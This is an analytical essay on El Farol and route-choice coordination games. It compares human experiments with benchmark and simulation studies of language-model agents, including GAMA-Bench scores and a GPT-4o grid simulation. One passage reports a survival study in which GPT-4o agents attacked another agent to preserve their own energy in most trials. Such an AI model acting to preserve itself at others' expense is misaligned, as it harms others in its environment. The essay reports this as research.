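Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, studied a game in which every player must choose one of two roads. In each of 12 sessions, 18 students in Bonn chose 200 times between a main road and a side road. With n drivers on it, the main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road took 12 + 3n. A driver's payoff was 40 minus the travel time. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both take 30 units and everyone earns 10. Any driver who switched alone would take longer, so every assignment of drivers that produces this split is a pure equilibrium. The students did not know the formulas, only that the main road would be faster if equal numbers used both.

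The side road had an average of 5.98 drivers in the six sessions where drivers learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also learned the time on the other road. But the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session. The drivers had not settled into a pure equilibrium after 200 rounds.

The students did not play the symmetric mixed equilibrium either. In that equilibrium, everyone makes a fresh random choice each round and takes the main road with probability 0.68, which would produce a standard deviation of 1.98 and about 7.8 changes of road per round. The students made only 4.8 changes per round with the limited feedback and 4.3 with the fuller feedback. Four of the 216 never switched.

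*An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour* (Chmura and Pitz, 2007) reports the same game with larger groups. The table's last column gives the standard deviation that would result if each driver independently took the side road with probability 1/3, which is the route-choice version of capacity-matching random play.

| Drivers | Equilibrium number on side road | Observed average | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation of independent drivers |
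|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 5.98 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 36 | 12 | 12.21 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 54 | 18 | 17.98 | 3.24 | 3.46 |
| 72 | 24 | 24.2 | 4.54 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 30.02 | 5.02 | 4.47 |

The averages are close to equilibrium at every group size, but the swings are about as large as random players would produce. Chmura and Pitz ran only one session at each size above 18, so the slightly larger swings in the two biggest groups could be due to chance.

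### Who switches, and when

A driver who has just sat in traffic might change roads to avoid the crowd. She might also stay, expecting everyone else to change. Selten and colleagues call the first habit direct and the second contrary, and they measured each student's tendency with Yule's Q:

Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋).

Here c₋ and s₋ are the number of times the student changed and stayed after a payoff below 10, and c₊ and s₊ are the corresponding counts after a payoff above 10. A student who changed after 20 of 50 payoffs below 10 and after 5 of 50 payoffs above 10 has a Q of (20 × 45 − 5 × 30)/(20 × 45 + 5 × 30), or about 0.71. Q ranges from −1 for perfectly contrary behavior to +1 for perfectly direct behavior.

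Selten and colleagues classed 44 percent of the students as direct, with a Q above 0.5, and 14 percent as contrary, with a Q below −0.5. The other 42 percent fell in between. The average Q was 0.28, so a population in which everyone leaned mildly towards switching after a bad round could match the human average without reproducing the differences between individuals.

In every session, students who changed roads more often earned less. Switching may have hurt them, since direct responders leave a crowded road together and can crowd the other one. But people who were already earning little had more reason to switch, and the correlation alone can't separate the two explanations.

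Selten and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether players must differ from the start to end up behaving differently. Each of 18 simulated drivers could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. A driver chose each rule with probability proportional to the rule's score, and added any positive payoff to the score of the rule it had used. All the drivers began with identical scores, but their random choices led to different experiences, and many came to rely mainly on one rule.

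The simulated results fell within the range of the human sessions on six measures, including the swings and the average Q. However, Selten and colleagues tried 12,100 sets of starting scores, and only one produced this match. The simulation is better evidence that identical learners can diverge in behavior than that people learn this way.

### People in the minority game

In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, Chmura and Pitz (2006) had groups of nine play the minority game for 100 rounds, choosing between two equally good roads. Every split of four and five is a pure equilibrium of this game, because a fifth driver who joins the four winners makes their road the crowded one, although Chmura and Pitz write that the game has no pure equilibrium.

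At most four of the nine players can win each round, so the highest possible average is 44.4 points per player over the session. If all nine chose by tossing a fair coin, they would average 36.3. In six sessions the players learned only whether they had won, and they averaged 37.4 (Chmura and Pitz report 37.89, which does not match their session figures). In six others they also learned how many had taken each road, and they averaged 40.8, more than halfway from the coin-toss average to the maximum.

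The standard deviation of the number on one road was 1.38 with the limited feedback and 1.01 with the fuller feedback. These correspond to volatilities of about 0.85 and 0.45, on a scale where coin-tossers score 1. Knowing the totals helped these players considerably, whereas knowing both travel times had helped Selten's drivers only a little. Results also varied a lot between groups given the same feedback. The best group averaged 43.3 points per player, close to perfect coordination, while another with the same feedback averaged 37.9.

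Players who changed roads more often again tended to earn less in 11 of the 12 sessions. Switching varied widely between groups in Chmura and Pitz's 2007 paper, from 0.59 changes per round in the session with the least switching to 5.17 in the session with the most. Nine players choosing roads by coin toss would make 4.5 changes per round on average.

*Strategies and evolution in the minority game* (2014) reports an experiment in which people submitted complete strategies, which they could test and revise between rounds. The strategies varied widely, yet the totals resembled the symmetric equilibrium. When the strategies competed in a simulated evolution, the survivors coordinated much better than the original population.

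### Sorting into entrants and stay-outs

Players can also escape the swings by sorting, with some of them always entering and the rest always staying out. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard models of learning lead to sorting if the game goes on long enough. In the simpler model, reinforcement learning, players repeat whatever has paid well. Player i's probability of entering, yᵢ, then tends to change in proportion to

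yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) × r × (c − 1 − the sum of the other players' probabilities).

In the six-player game, c − 1 is 1.1. If everyone enters with probability 0.22, the probabilities of each player's five opponents add up to 1.1, and nobody has a reason to change. If one player's probability drifts up to 0.32, each of the others faces a sum of 1.2 and starts entering less. Entry then becomes more profitable for the first player, who enters more, and the others enter even less. The mixed equilibrium is therefore unstable, and a small accidental difference can grow until some players always enter and others never do.

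The proof does not say how long this takes. Duffy and Hopkins therefore ran nine sessions of 100 rounds with a fixed capacity, three under each of three conditions:

- With limited information, students saw only their own payoffs and did not know that they were playing a game with other people.
- With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered.
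- With full information, they also saw what each of the other five had chosen, listed by player number.

Two of the three groups with full information sorted completely. One kept the same two entrants from round 54 to the end, and the other did so from round 85. The third sorted only for rounds 63 to 69. None of the six groups in the other conditions had sorted completely by the end, though those with limited information were getting close.

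Duffy and Hopkins used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the six players shared the entries. It is 0 if all six enter equally often and 0.667 if two players make all the entries. Over the last 50 rounds it averaged 0.58 with full information, 0.52 with limited information and 0.45 with aggregate information. Six players who all entered at random with the equilibrium probability would score a little above 0.1, so people had taken on different roles in every condition. Students with aggregate information, who knew the rules and the totals, were if anything less sorted into roles than students with limited information, who did not know that other players existed.

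Neither learning model predicts that seeing individual choices helps, because reinforcement learners use only their own payoffs and players in fictitious play need only the total. People may use the list of choices to see who is determined to enter, and then give way. In the group that sorted first, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 in one ten-round stretch before one of them gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case, and each condition had only three groups, so the explanation remains a guess.

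Staying out also cost players little, since a regular entrant earned only 20 cents a round more than someone who stayed out. In the ten-player bar, regulars earn twice as much as those at home, so people might resist sorting into these roles for longer. They also might not discover turn-taking, the fairer solution. Duffy and Hopkins saw no sign of it, even though the six students would have earned the most by taking turns as the only entrant.

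### Human patterns that can be measured

These experiments suggest four tests of whether a group of agents behaves like people. Mean attendance is again the weakest. The other three need round-by-round records, and two of them also need each player's choices. The human results also depend on payoffs and feedback, so a fair comparison would have agents and people play the same game.

| Pattern | What to measure | What people did |
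|---|---|---|
| Mean attendance | Average total compared with the equilibrium number | Selten and colleagues: 5.98 and 6.06, with an equilibrium of 6 |
| Variance | Swings compared with those of independent random players | Chmura and Pitz: volatility of about 0.85 with limited feedback and 0.45 with fuller feedback |
| Switching after a loss | Each player's rate of changing after bad and good rounds | Selten and colleagues: 44 percent direct, 14 percent contrary, 42 percent in between |
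| Sorting | Whether the same players keep entering or staying out | Duffy and Hopkins: complete by round 100 in two of three groups that saw individual choices, and in none of the other six |

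## GAMA-Bench: ten copies of one model decide whether to go

The ten-player bar in the earlier example comes from GAMA-Bench, the first broad benchmark, or standard test, of language models to include El Farol. Huang and colleagues released the benchmark, which also contains seven other games, in 2024. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revised account, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All ten players are copies of the same model, and they know in advance that they will play 20 rounds. The bar's capacity is six, and the payoffs are 10, 0 and 5. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so the copies can answer the same prompt differently, and ran the game five times for each model.

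### What the agents read

The prompt gives each agent the rules, the payoffs, the capacity and a goal: "Your goal is to maximize your fun." It also instructs the agent to go "when you predict fewer than R of the players will go" and otherwise to stay at home. R is the capacity as a share of the group, here 60 percent. The agent's earlier choices and payoffs remain in the conversation.

This instruction differs slightly from the rules, because an agent following it should stay home if it predicts exactly six guests out of ten, which is a good night under the rules. Like Arthur's simulated players, the agents are supposed to forecast attendance and act on the forecast. But ten copies of one model start without the different predictors that kept his players from acting alike.

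The game has two versions. In the explicit version, everyone learns after each round how many players went and whether the bar was overcrowded. In the implicit version, players who stayed home learn neither. Those who went can still tell whether it was overcrowded from their payoff, which is 10 if there was room and 0 if there was not.

In the implicit version, agents can easily stay away for too long. Suppose all ten go in the first round and earn 0. If they all stay at home in the second, each earns 5 and none learns that the bar was empty. An agent can discover that there is room only by going and risking another 0. Huang and colleagues saw a mild form of this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Its copies tended to go in the first round, find the bar overcrowded and then prefer to stay at home. In the implicit version, they took from roughly round two to round six to discover that there was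 room again, and they went less often on average than in the explicit version. For simplicity, Huang and colleagues score only the implicit version.

### What the score rewards

The score depends on how far attendance is from capacity in each round. If K is the number of rounds and aⱼ is the share of players who go in round j, the average miss is

S = (1/K) × the sum over all rounds of |aⱼ − R|.

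Huang and colleagues convert this to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (max(R, 1 − R) − S) / max(R, 1 − R).

With a capacity of 60 percent, the divisor is 0.6. Each guest above or below six therefore costs 16.7 points in that round.

If all ten agents make the same choice every round, going in 60 percent of rounds earns them a score of only 20. Attendance misses the target of 0.6 by 0.4 when they all go and by 0.6 when they all stay home, so the average miss is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The formula takes the absolute value before averaging over rounds, so a full bar one week does not cancel out an empty one the next. The highest score these agents can get is 33.3, by all going every round.

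The score is a poorer guide to what the players earn. The table applies the formula and the payoffs to several ways of playing.

| Way of playing | Score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly six go every round | 100 | 8 |
| Exactly five go every round | 83 | 7.5 |
| Exactly seven go every round | 83 | 1.5 |
| Each goes independently with probability 0.6 | 80 | 5.1 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 75 | 6.2 |
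| Each goes independently with probability 0.39 | 63 | 6.6 |
| All ten go every round | 33 | 0 |
| All ten go together in 60 percent of rounds | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody ever goes | 0 | 5 |

The formula treats one guest too many and one too few as equally bad, although an extra guest spoils the evening for everyone at the bar, while a missing guest means only that one player earns 5 less. When players decide independently at random, lowering their probability of going below 0.6 reduces their score but raises their payoffs until the probability reaches about 0.39. A group that never goes gets the lowest possible score, yet its members earn 5 each, nearly as much as players who go independently with probability 0.6. The prompt asks agents to maximise their own fun, so an agent could follow it sensibly and still lower its group's score.

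Huang and colleagues call going with probability 60 percent the optimal strategy because they overlook the pure equilibria, in which six players go and four stay home. These meet the definition of equilibrium in their own appendix. In both the paper and their conference talk, they consider only the cases in which everybody goes or nobody does. Yet their formula gives a score of 100 only when exactly six players go every round, as in the pure equilibria and in turn-taking. Going with probability 60 percent scores 80 and earns 5.1 per player, compared with 8 when exactly six go.

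The same mistake affects GAMA-Bench's classification of El Farol as a cooperative game, in which equilibrium play is supposed to maximise the group's total payoff. The pure equilibria do this, but the symmetric mixed equilibrium doesn't.

### Thirteen models

The benchmark covers models from 2023 and 2024, which are several generations old. The table gives their El Farol scores, the standard deviation over five runs, and the average distance from six guests that each score implies. The last column gives each model's score on another GAMA-Bench game, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average. The numbers after GPT-3.5 identify versions. B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

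| Model | El Farol score | Standard deviation | Average distance from six guests | Two-thirds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | 74.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 22.1 | 1.8 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 68.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 63.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106) | 64.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 59.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 84.0 |
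| Mixtral 8x22B | 39.3 | 12.2 | 3.6 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 33.5 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.0 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 91.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 20.5 | 24.2 | 4.8 | 94.3 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 17.0 | 25.5 | 5.0 | 93.2 |

No model's average reaches 80, the score independent players would get by going with probability 0.6. The two highest averages are about what players would get by flipping fair coins. When Huang and colleagues varied the capacity from 0 to 100 percent, copies of GPT-3.5 (0125) still went about half the time, much as if they were flipping coins. The model's score of 68.7 is therefore weak evidence that it understood the game.

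In the two-thirds game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons this through, they all choose 0, so identical reasoning doesn't hurt the players. The score rises as the chosen numbers fall towards 0. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 95.4, which corresponds to an average choice of 4.6, but only 37.2 at El Farol. The gap is wider for GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 91.6 in the two-thirds game and 23.0 at El Farol. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the largest model does better than the smallest in the two-thirds game but far worse at El Farol.

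The inversion does not hold for every model, though. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B do fairly well at both games, and Gemini 1.0 Pro ranks tenth in both. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. The LLaMA pattern also comes from a single model family, and Mori and Johnson later tested the effect of model size separately.

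### Caution, correlation or the formula

Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 3.1 405B to "conservative" strategies that favour staying at home. They say GPT-4o also tends to avoid the risk of overcrowding. They connect this with GPT-4 Turbo's choices in other games, such as ordering the cheap dish when the group splits the bill.

The score alone can't show that GPT-4 Turbo was cautious. Its 23.0 would result if an average of 1.4 players went and the bar was never overcrowded, but also if all ten went together in 69 percent of rounds and stayed home in the rest. Players would earn an average of about 5.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Huang and colleagues plotted attendance for each round, which would distinguish the two cases, so their description of the model as cautious deserves some weight. If they are right, the formula understates how well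 the model did. Its copies would have earned more than agents who each went independently 60 percent of the time, even though those agents would score 80.

The experiments with other capacities provide a cleaner check on four models. With a capacity of 0 percent, even one guest makes the bar overcrowded, so nobody should go. With a capacity of 100 percent, overcrowding is impossible and everybody should go. No coordination is needed in either case, and the formula reduces to the share of correct choices. Converting the scores gives the share of decisions to go:

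| Model | Capacity 0 percent | Capacity 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 46.5% | 60.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 27.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Correct play | 0% | 100% |

All four stayed at home too often when going was safe. This looks like caution, but part of it may come from the prompt. An agent that expects all ten to go does not predict "fewer than" 100 percent, so following the instruction means staying at home, even though the rules guarantee it 10 for going. Caution also can't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro went in a fifth of its decisions when going always gave 0. GPT-4o responded to the capacity much more than GPT-3.5 did, but their almost equal scores in the standard game do not show this difference.

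The best evidence that the copies' choices are correlated comes from changing the temperature. At zero, LLaMA 3.1 70B scored 6.7, exactly what ten copies would score if they all went in four rounds and all stayed home in the other sixteen. Eight solitary visits in different rounds would give the same score, but copies with the same prompt and almost no randomness are more likely to make the same choice. The score jumped to 50.0 at a temperature of 0.2 and was 64.2 at 1. The small amount of randomness at 0.2 is unlikely to have made the model much more willing to go, but it could have let the copies' choices, and then their histories, diverge.

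The other three models in the table scored between 37.5 and 66.7 at temperature zero. Agents that always act together can score at most 33.3, so the copies of each of these models must have chosen differently in at least some rounds. Commercial models sometimes answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, and one early difference is enough to give two agents different experiences to base later choices on.

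Such early differences might also explain why GPT-4o's five runs scored so differently, at 95.0, 41.7, 70.8, 55.0 and 87.5. In the best run, attendance was off by only 0.3 players on average. Players who each went independently with probability 0.6 would be off by about 1.2, and would almost never average 0.3 over 20 rounds by luck. Perhaps some copies had good nights early on and kept going, while the others kept collecting their 5 at home and learned nothing that might change their decision. The score would be close to 100 if six happened to become regulars, but around 40 if only two or three did, because places would be left empty every night. This is a guess, but it would explain how the same behaviour could produce both high and low scores.

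Caution also does more harm when the players' choices are correlated. In a varied group, someone bolder can take the place a cautious player leaves, but when all ten players are copies of the cautious one, nobody takes it.

Huang and colleagues report that telling GPT-3.5 to be cooperative improved its El Farol play, but the score rose only from 73.3 to 74.2, well within the variation between ordinary runs. Asking it to think step by step gave 71.7. Telling it to act as a mathematician lowered the score to 60.0, a larger change, though only one score was reported for that prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. Its scores ranged from 27.5 to 60.8 across five phrasings of the same rules, so its low place in the table may depend partly on the prompt Huang and colleagues used.

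### After 2024

There appear to be no published GAMA-Bench scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. The leaderboard on the project's page, CUHK-ARISE's *GAMA-Bench* (2023), lists the same 13 models, and its most recent addition was GPT-4o, in November 2024.

Researchers have tested newer models on El Farol, but not in ways that allow comparison with the old scores. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests 25 models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6, on 38 games, one of which is El Farol. Its main results combine many games or concern the prisoner's dilemma, so they do not show how any model performed in El Farol. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a bar that is overcrowded when half the group goes, with payoffs of 10 for a good night, −5 for a bad one and 0 for staying at home. With these payoffs, going is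 worthwhile if the chance of finding room is above one third, compared with one half in GAMA-Bench.

The closest later experiment, in Ilami and Heydari's *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), used an older and much smaller model. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played El Farol for 20 rounds, and each received an anonymous summary of the previous round's outcome. Agents could also be linked to particular others, whose past choices they then saw. Ilami and Heydari tested seven levels of linking, from none to all 90 possible links, with 12 runs at each. The group's total payoff tended to fall as agents saw more. Ilami and Heydari explain this by saying that agents who see more of one another's choices respond to them more strongly, so they swing together between overfilling the bar and leaving it empty. In Duffy and Hopkins's market-entry game, by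 contrast, seeing individual choices seemed to help students coordinate.

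## A simulated bar whose agents were given no task

GAMA-Bench's agents are told the bar's capacity and the payoffs, and instructed to maximise their fun. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) left out all three. They put 20 copies of GPT-4o on a simulated grid with a bar in the middle and let them move, talk and take notes for 1,000 steps. Attendance rose until the bar was crowded, then settled slightly above the crowding threshold. Takata and colleagues conclude that the agents developed their own motivation to go to the bar and weighed it against the crowding much as people do. The attendance pattern held in all ten runs, but simpler explanations fit most of it equally well.

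### The grid and the prompt

The grid is 50 squares wide and 50 high, and the bar occupies a 10-by-10 block at the centre. The agents start at random positions with no memories. At each step, every agent moves one square in one of four directions or stays where it is. It also writes a message, which reaches other agents within a distance of five, and a memory, which the software copies into its next prompt. The message and the memory can each be up to 280 characters long, so an agent retains only what it fits into its latest memory.

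Each agent's prompt places it in a two-dimensional grid, where it can move freely and interact with others, and describes a 10-by-10 "El Farol Bar" centred at (0, 0). The prompt also includes the agent's name, position, previous memory and any messages from nearby. An agent inside the bar also reads either that the bar is comfortable or that it is "not comfortable due to crowding". An agent outside reads that it is outside, but not whether the bar is comfortable.

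The prompt gives no goal or payoffs, and it does not state the bar's capacity or how many agents are in the bar or on the grid. An agent that has never been inside the bar when it was crowded has not read that it can become crowded. The simulation is therefore an unstated coordination task, meaning that agents must fit their actions together although their instructions omit the goal, the capacity or a rule for who does what.

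The abstract calls the 60 percent threshold "prompt-specified", but the printed prompt does not include it. The threshold exists only in the software, which uses it to choose between the two sentences about comfort. Takata and colleagues set the crowding threshold at 12 agents, which suggests that the bar is already crowded when the twelfth agent enters. Elsewhere they count it as crowded only when more than 60 percent of the agents are inside. The capacity is therefore either 11 or 12, depending on which definition applies.

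Unlike Arthur's game, the simulation has no separate evenings. An agent can turn back halfway, or leave as soon as it reads that the bar is uncomfortable.

### Why the task was left open

Takata and colleagues argue that economists had to leave out the everyday customs of going to a bar to get a game they could analyse. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about such customs, so they might reintroduce some of them. Telling the agents to maximise their fun would have settled in advance much of what the experiment was meant to find out.

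Two of the three researchers used the same approach to study survival in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). They placed agents on a grid where they needed energy to stay alive, and described only the surroundings and the available actions, so that any survival behaviour would develop without instructions to survive.

However, an agent without a task may invent one. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, put ten copies of Llama 2, a small model from Meta, in an empty field with no bar. After the first step, one agent noted in its memory that it had no specific goal. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents, with votes and a rotating leadership, searching for hidden treasure, although the field contained none. An experimenter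 who leaves out the goal may therefore have to work out what the agents are pursuing.

### How the bar filled

In the run that Takata and colleagues describe in most detail, some agents first entered the bar while others gathered outside. Many of those outside gradually went in, though a few were still there at the end. Attendance rose almost without interruption to the threshold, stayed near it for a while and then exceeded it. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12.

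The agents were not wandering at random. The bar covers 100 of the grid's 2,500 squares, so if the 20 agents were scattered at random, an average of 0.8 agents would be in the bar.

The agents wrote different kinds of messages in different places. Those heading for the bar alone invited others to join them, those in groups outside wrote about waiting, and those inside wrote about enjoying themselves. The same agent could write all three kinds during a run.

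Takata and colleagues also counted how often agents chose to stay where they were. The table combines the actions from all ten runs.

| Where the agent was | "Stay" when the bar was not crowded | "Stay" when the bar was crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the bar | 76.5% | 42.4% |
| Outside the bar | 39.0% | 81.2% |

Takata and colleagues interpret the first row as pressure to leave a crowded bar and the second as waiting outside for conditions to improve. The evidence for the first interpretation is much better. Agents inside read about the crowding as soon as it began, and they moved more. They also tended to head away from the bar, especially if they were deep inside, while agents in an uncrowded bar tended to move further in. The direction matters because an agent could move without leaving the bar, so fewer "stay" actions alone do not show that more agents left.

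### What agents outside could know

Agents outside read the same sentence whether the bar was empty or full. They could learn about crowding only from their own notes from an earlier visit or from a message, and either could be out of date by the time they acted on it. The rise from 39.0 to 81.2 percent therefore does not show that they were responding to the crowding.

Time could explain part of the rise. Because attendance climbed fairly steadily at first, many of the uncrowded steps came early in a run, when agents were still walking to the bar. The crowded steps came later, after the agents outside had time to form groups.

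Different agents were also outside at different times. Suppose 12 of the 20 agents head for the bar and stay put in 11 percent of their steps on the way, while the other eight remain outside and stay put in 81 percent of theirs. "Stay" then makes up 39 percent of actions while all 20 are outside, and 81 percent of actions outside once the 12 have gone in and made the bar crowded. This matches the observed figures without any agent outside changing its behaviour or knowing that the bar is full.

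The percentages are shares of the 200,000 actions that 200 agents took across the ten runs. An agent that stood outside for 500 steps contributed 500 observations, so a few agents that stayed outside for long periods could have a large effect on the percentages.

Takata and colleagues quote a message from an agent just outside the bar saying that it was "waiting for more agents to join us", which suggests that it stood still to wait for company rather than for a place inside. In the treasure-hunting study, which had no bar, they found that agents rarely stayed put when they could not exchange messages, but often did when they could reach others nearby.

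The agents' speeds also fit poorly with the idea that they were waiting for the crowding to ease. Agents outside approached the bar faster when it was crowded than when it was not, and slowed down sharply near the edge. If they had known about the crowding and were waiting, they would have had no reason to hurry. A better test would use the recorded messages and memories to compare agents that had just received news of crowding with agents that had not, at the same distance and the same stage of the run.

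In every run, the agents clustered before the bar became crowded, which Takata and colleagues offer as further evidence that the agents were being sociable. They counted the agents as clustered once more than 60 percent were within ten squares of the group's average position, and the bar as crowded once more than 60 percent were inside.

This order could follow from geometry alone. The sides of the bar are only five squares from its centre. If agents walk towards the bar from all directions, their average position will be near its centre, and most of them will come within ten squares of that point before they reach the door. They would then count as a cluster before entering the bar, even if they never exchanged a message.

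### Where the motivation came from

Takata and colleagues call the agents' motivation to go to the bar spontaneous because nothing in the prompt mentions wanting to go. They also suggest that GPT-4o probably learned from its training text that if there is a bar, one goes to it. If so, the motivation came from the word "bar" and was spontaneous only in the sense that the experimenters did not state it in the prompt.

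Even that may overstate the word's effect. The bar is the only place the prompt mentions, and the agent receives the bar's exact coordinates. A model given no task might go to any landmark described this way.

The library comparison supports this possibility. Takata and colleagues replaced "bar" with "library" and kept everything else the same. The agents still went, but mostly on their own, without first gathering in groups. The word "together" was prominent in their messages about the bar but much less so in those about the library. The kind of place seems to have affected how the agents went and what they wrote to one another, but not whether they went.

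For the library, Takata and colleagues show only pictures of the agents' positions and most frequent words. They give no attendance figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the library filled as quickly as the bar or settled at the same level. A neutral label such as "area A" would also have helped to show whether the agents were drawn to a place because it had a name or because it was a place people enjoy.

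### Whether GPT-4o recognised the problem

The prompt uses the name "El Farol Bar", and GPT-4o's training text very probably included discussions of Arthur's problem, so the agents might have been acting out a story they already knew. Takata and colleagues say in a note to the printed prompt that shortening the name to "Bar" "did not fundamentally alter" the agents' behaviour. This suggests that the famous name alone was not responsible, but they give no figures for the renamed version. Removing "El Farol" also leaves the word "bar" in place, so it does not test what the library comparison tests.

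A model may recognise an experiment without being told its name. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 social simulations with language models, in which the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked them to identify its purpose. The models succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases. Their success rate was about 84 percent for strategic games and social dilemmas, but only 25 percent for open-ended agent societies, a category with just ten simulations. Giving the agents no goal may therefore have made the bar harder to recognise. Takata and colleagues do not report the easy check of asking GPT-4o what it thought the experiment was about.

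Even if the model recognized the El Farol problem, that would not explain everything. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend a different experiment against the same objection. In their naming game, agents meet in pairs and succeed if they choose the same name, and eventually the whole population uses one name. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a model may know this kind of game without knowing which name will win, because that depends on who meets whom and what happens when they meet.

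Their argument applies in part to the bar. An agent that knew about El Farol would still not know whether it should be one of the 12 inside. It also could not deliberately bring attendance to 60 percent, because the prompt gives neither the size of the group nor the number in the bar. But an agent that recognised the problem could have learned from it to leave a crowded bar, and this might be all it needed.

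GPT-4o can also be very sensitive to how an experimenter describes a situation. In one of Masumori and Ikegami's tests, two agents had little energy left and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials under the ordinary prompt, but in 16.7 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per prompt, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop is still a reason to want figures for the renamed bar.

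### Why attendance settled slightly above 12

The sentence about comfort works much like a thermostat. Agents that never thought about one another could still regulate attendance if they drifted towards the bar when outside, started to walk out when they read that it was uncomfortable, and otherwise stayed in. Below the threshold, agents would enter and few would leave, so attendance would rise. Departures would become common only above the threshold, so arrivals and departures could balance only there. Attendance would therefore settle a little above the threshold, even if no agent knew what the threshold was.

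This would also explain why identical agents don't all leave at once. Everyone in the bar reads about the crowding at the same step, but the agents near the edge get out first. Once enough have left, the others read that the bar is comfortable again and can stop heading out. The agents' different positions break the symmetry, and their different memories and messages probably help, as does the randomness in the model's replies at a temperature of 0.7.

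The agents may have reasoned in more elaborate ways, but attendance near 12 is weak evidence that they did, because the software supplies the threshold and a very simple response is enough to keep attendance near it. Takata and colleagues tested only one threshold. Moving it to 6 or 16 would have shown whether attendance follows the feedback or stays near 12 for some other reason.

### "Satisficing" without an aim

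Takata and colleagues describe the result as human-like satisficing. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. To call a choice satisficing, one has to know what the chooser wanted and what level of success they would accept, and the prompt specifies neither.

The prompt's only criterion is whether the bar is comfortable, and the agents did badly by that standard. If attendance stays slightly above the threshold, the bar is uncomfortable most of the time. If 13 of the 20 agents were inside at every step, the group would score about 92 on GAMA-Bench's formula, but with its payoffs the 20 agents would earn an average of only 1.75 each, compared with 5 for staying at home. Mori and Johnson point out that Takata and colleagues did not measure how often or how badly the bar was overloaded, or compare the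 agents with a mathematical baseline.

The agents may not have minded the discomfort. One inside the crowded bar wrote, "Let's keep the positive energy flowing despite the crowd!" If they valued company more than comfort, a crowded bar was what they wanted. Takata and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that social motivations often outweighed rational optimisation, though it is not irrational to go to a crowded bar for company. Slow reactions to the comfort sentence would produce the same attendance, as would a willingness to settle for a slightly crowded bar, so we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the totals.

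Little evidence supports the comparison with people, either. Takata and colleagues had no human players, and the drivers in Selten's experiments averaged almost exactly the equilibrium number instead of staying above it. *The PIMMUR Principles* asks researchers who claim that simulated agents behave like people to compare them with data about people. The simulated bar study did not do this, although researchers could make the comparison by letting people move around the same grid with the same sentences on their screens.

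### Hashtags, an obliging guest and a group exit

In one run, after step 900, agents began adding hashtags such as "#collaboration" and "#positivity" to their messages. The hashtags started in one group and quickly spread to others. Takata and colleagues see this spread as the beginning of shared norms.

There is little sign that shared hashtags kept agents in the bar. Attendance settled in all ten runs, even those without hashtags, and Takata and colleagues saw no apparent link between sharing a hashtag and moving or gathering together. In the empty field of the treasure-hunting study, one agent used "#cooperation" in the first step, before the group had done anything that called for cooperation. The tags may be part of how these models write short messages. In the bar study, the 280-character limit, the same as for an ordinary post on X, may have encouraged them.

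Agent 18 repeatedly left the bar when it became crowded. It once wrote, "I will move to (6, 0) to create more space". Takata and colleagues call this altruism and treat it as a social role that emerged from the agents' interactions.

But leaving a crowded bar also relieves the agent's own discomfort, and (6, 0) is only just outside, close enough to keep talking to the others. The explanation in the message is not strong evidence of the motive, because the prompt asks for the action first, so the model writes the explanation after choosing what to do. The agent could still have carried a plan over from an earlier memory.

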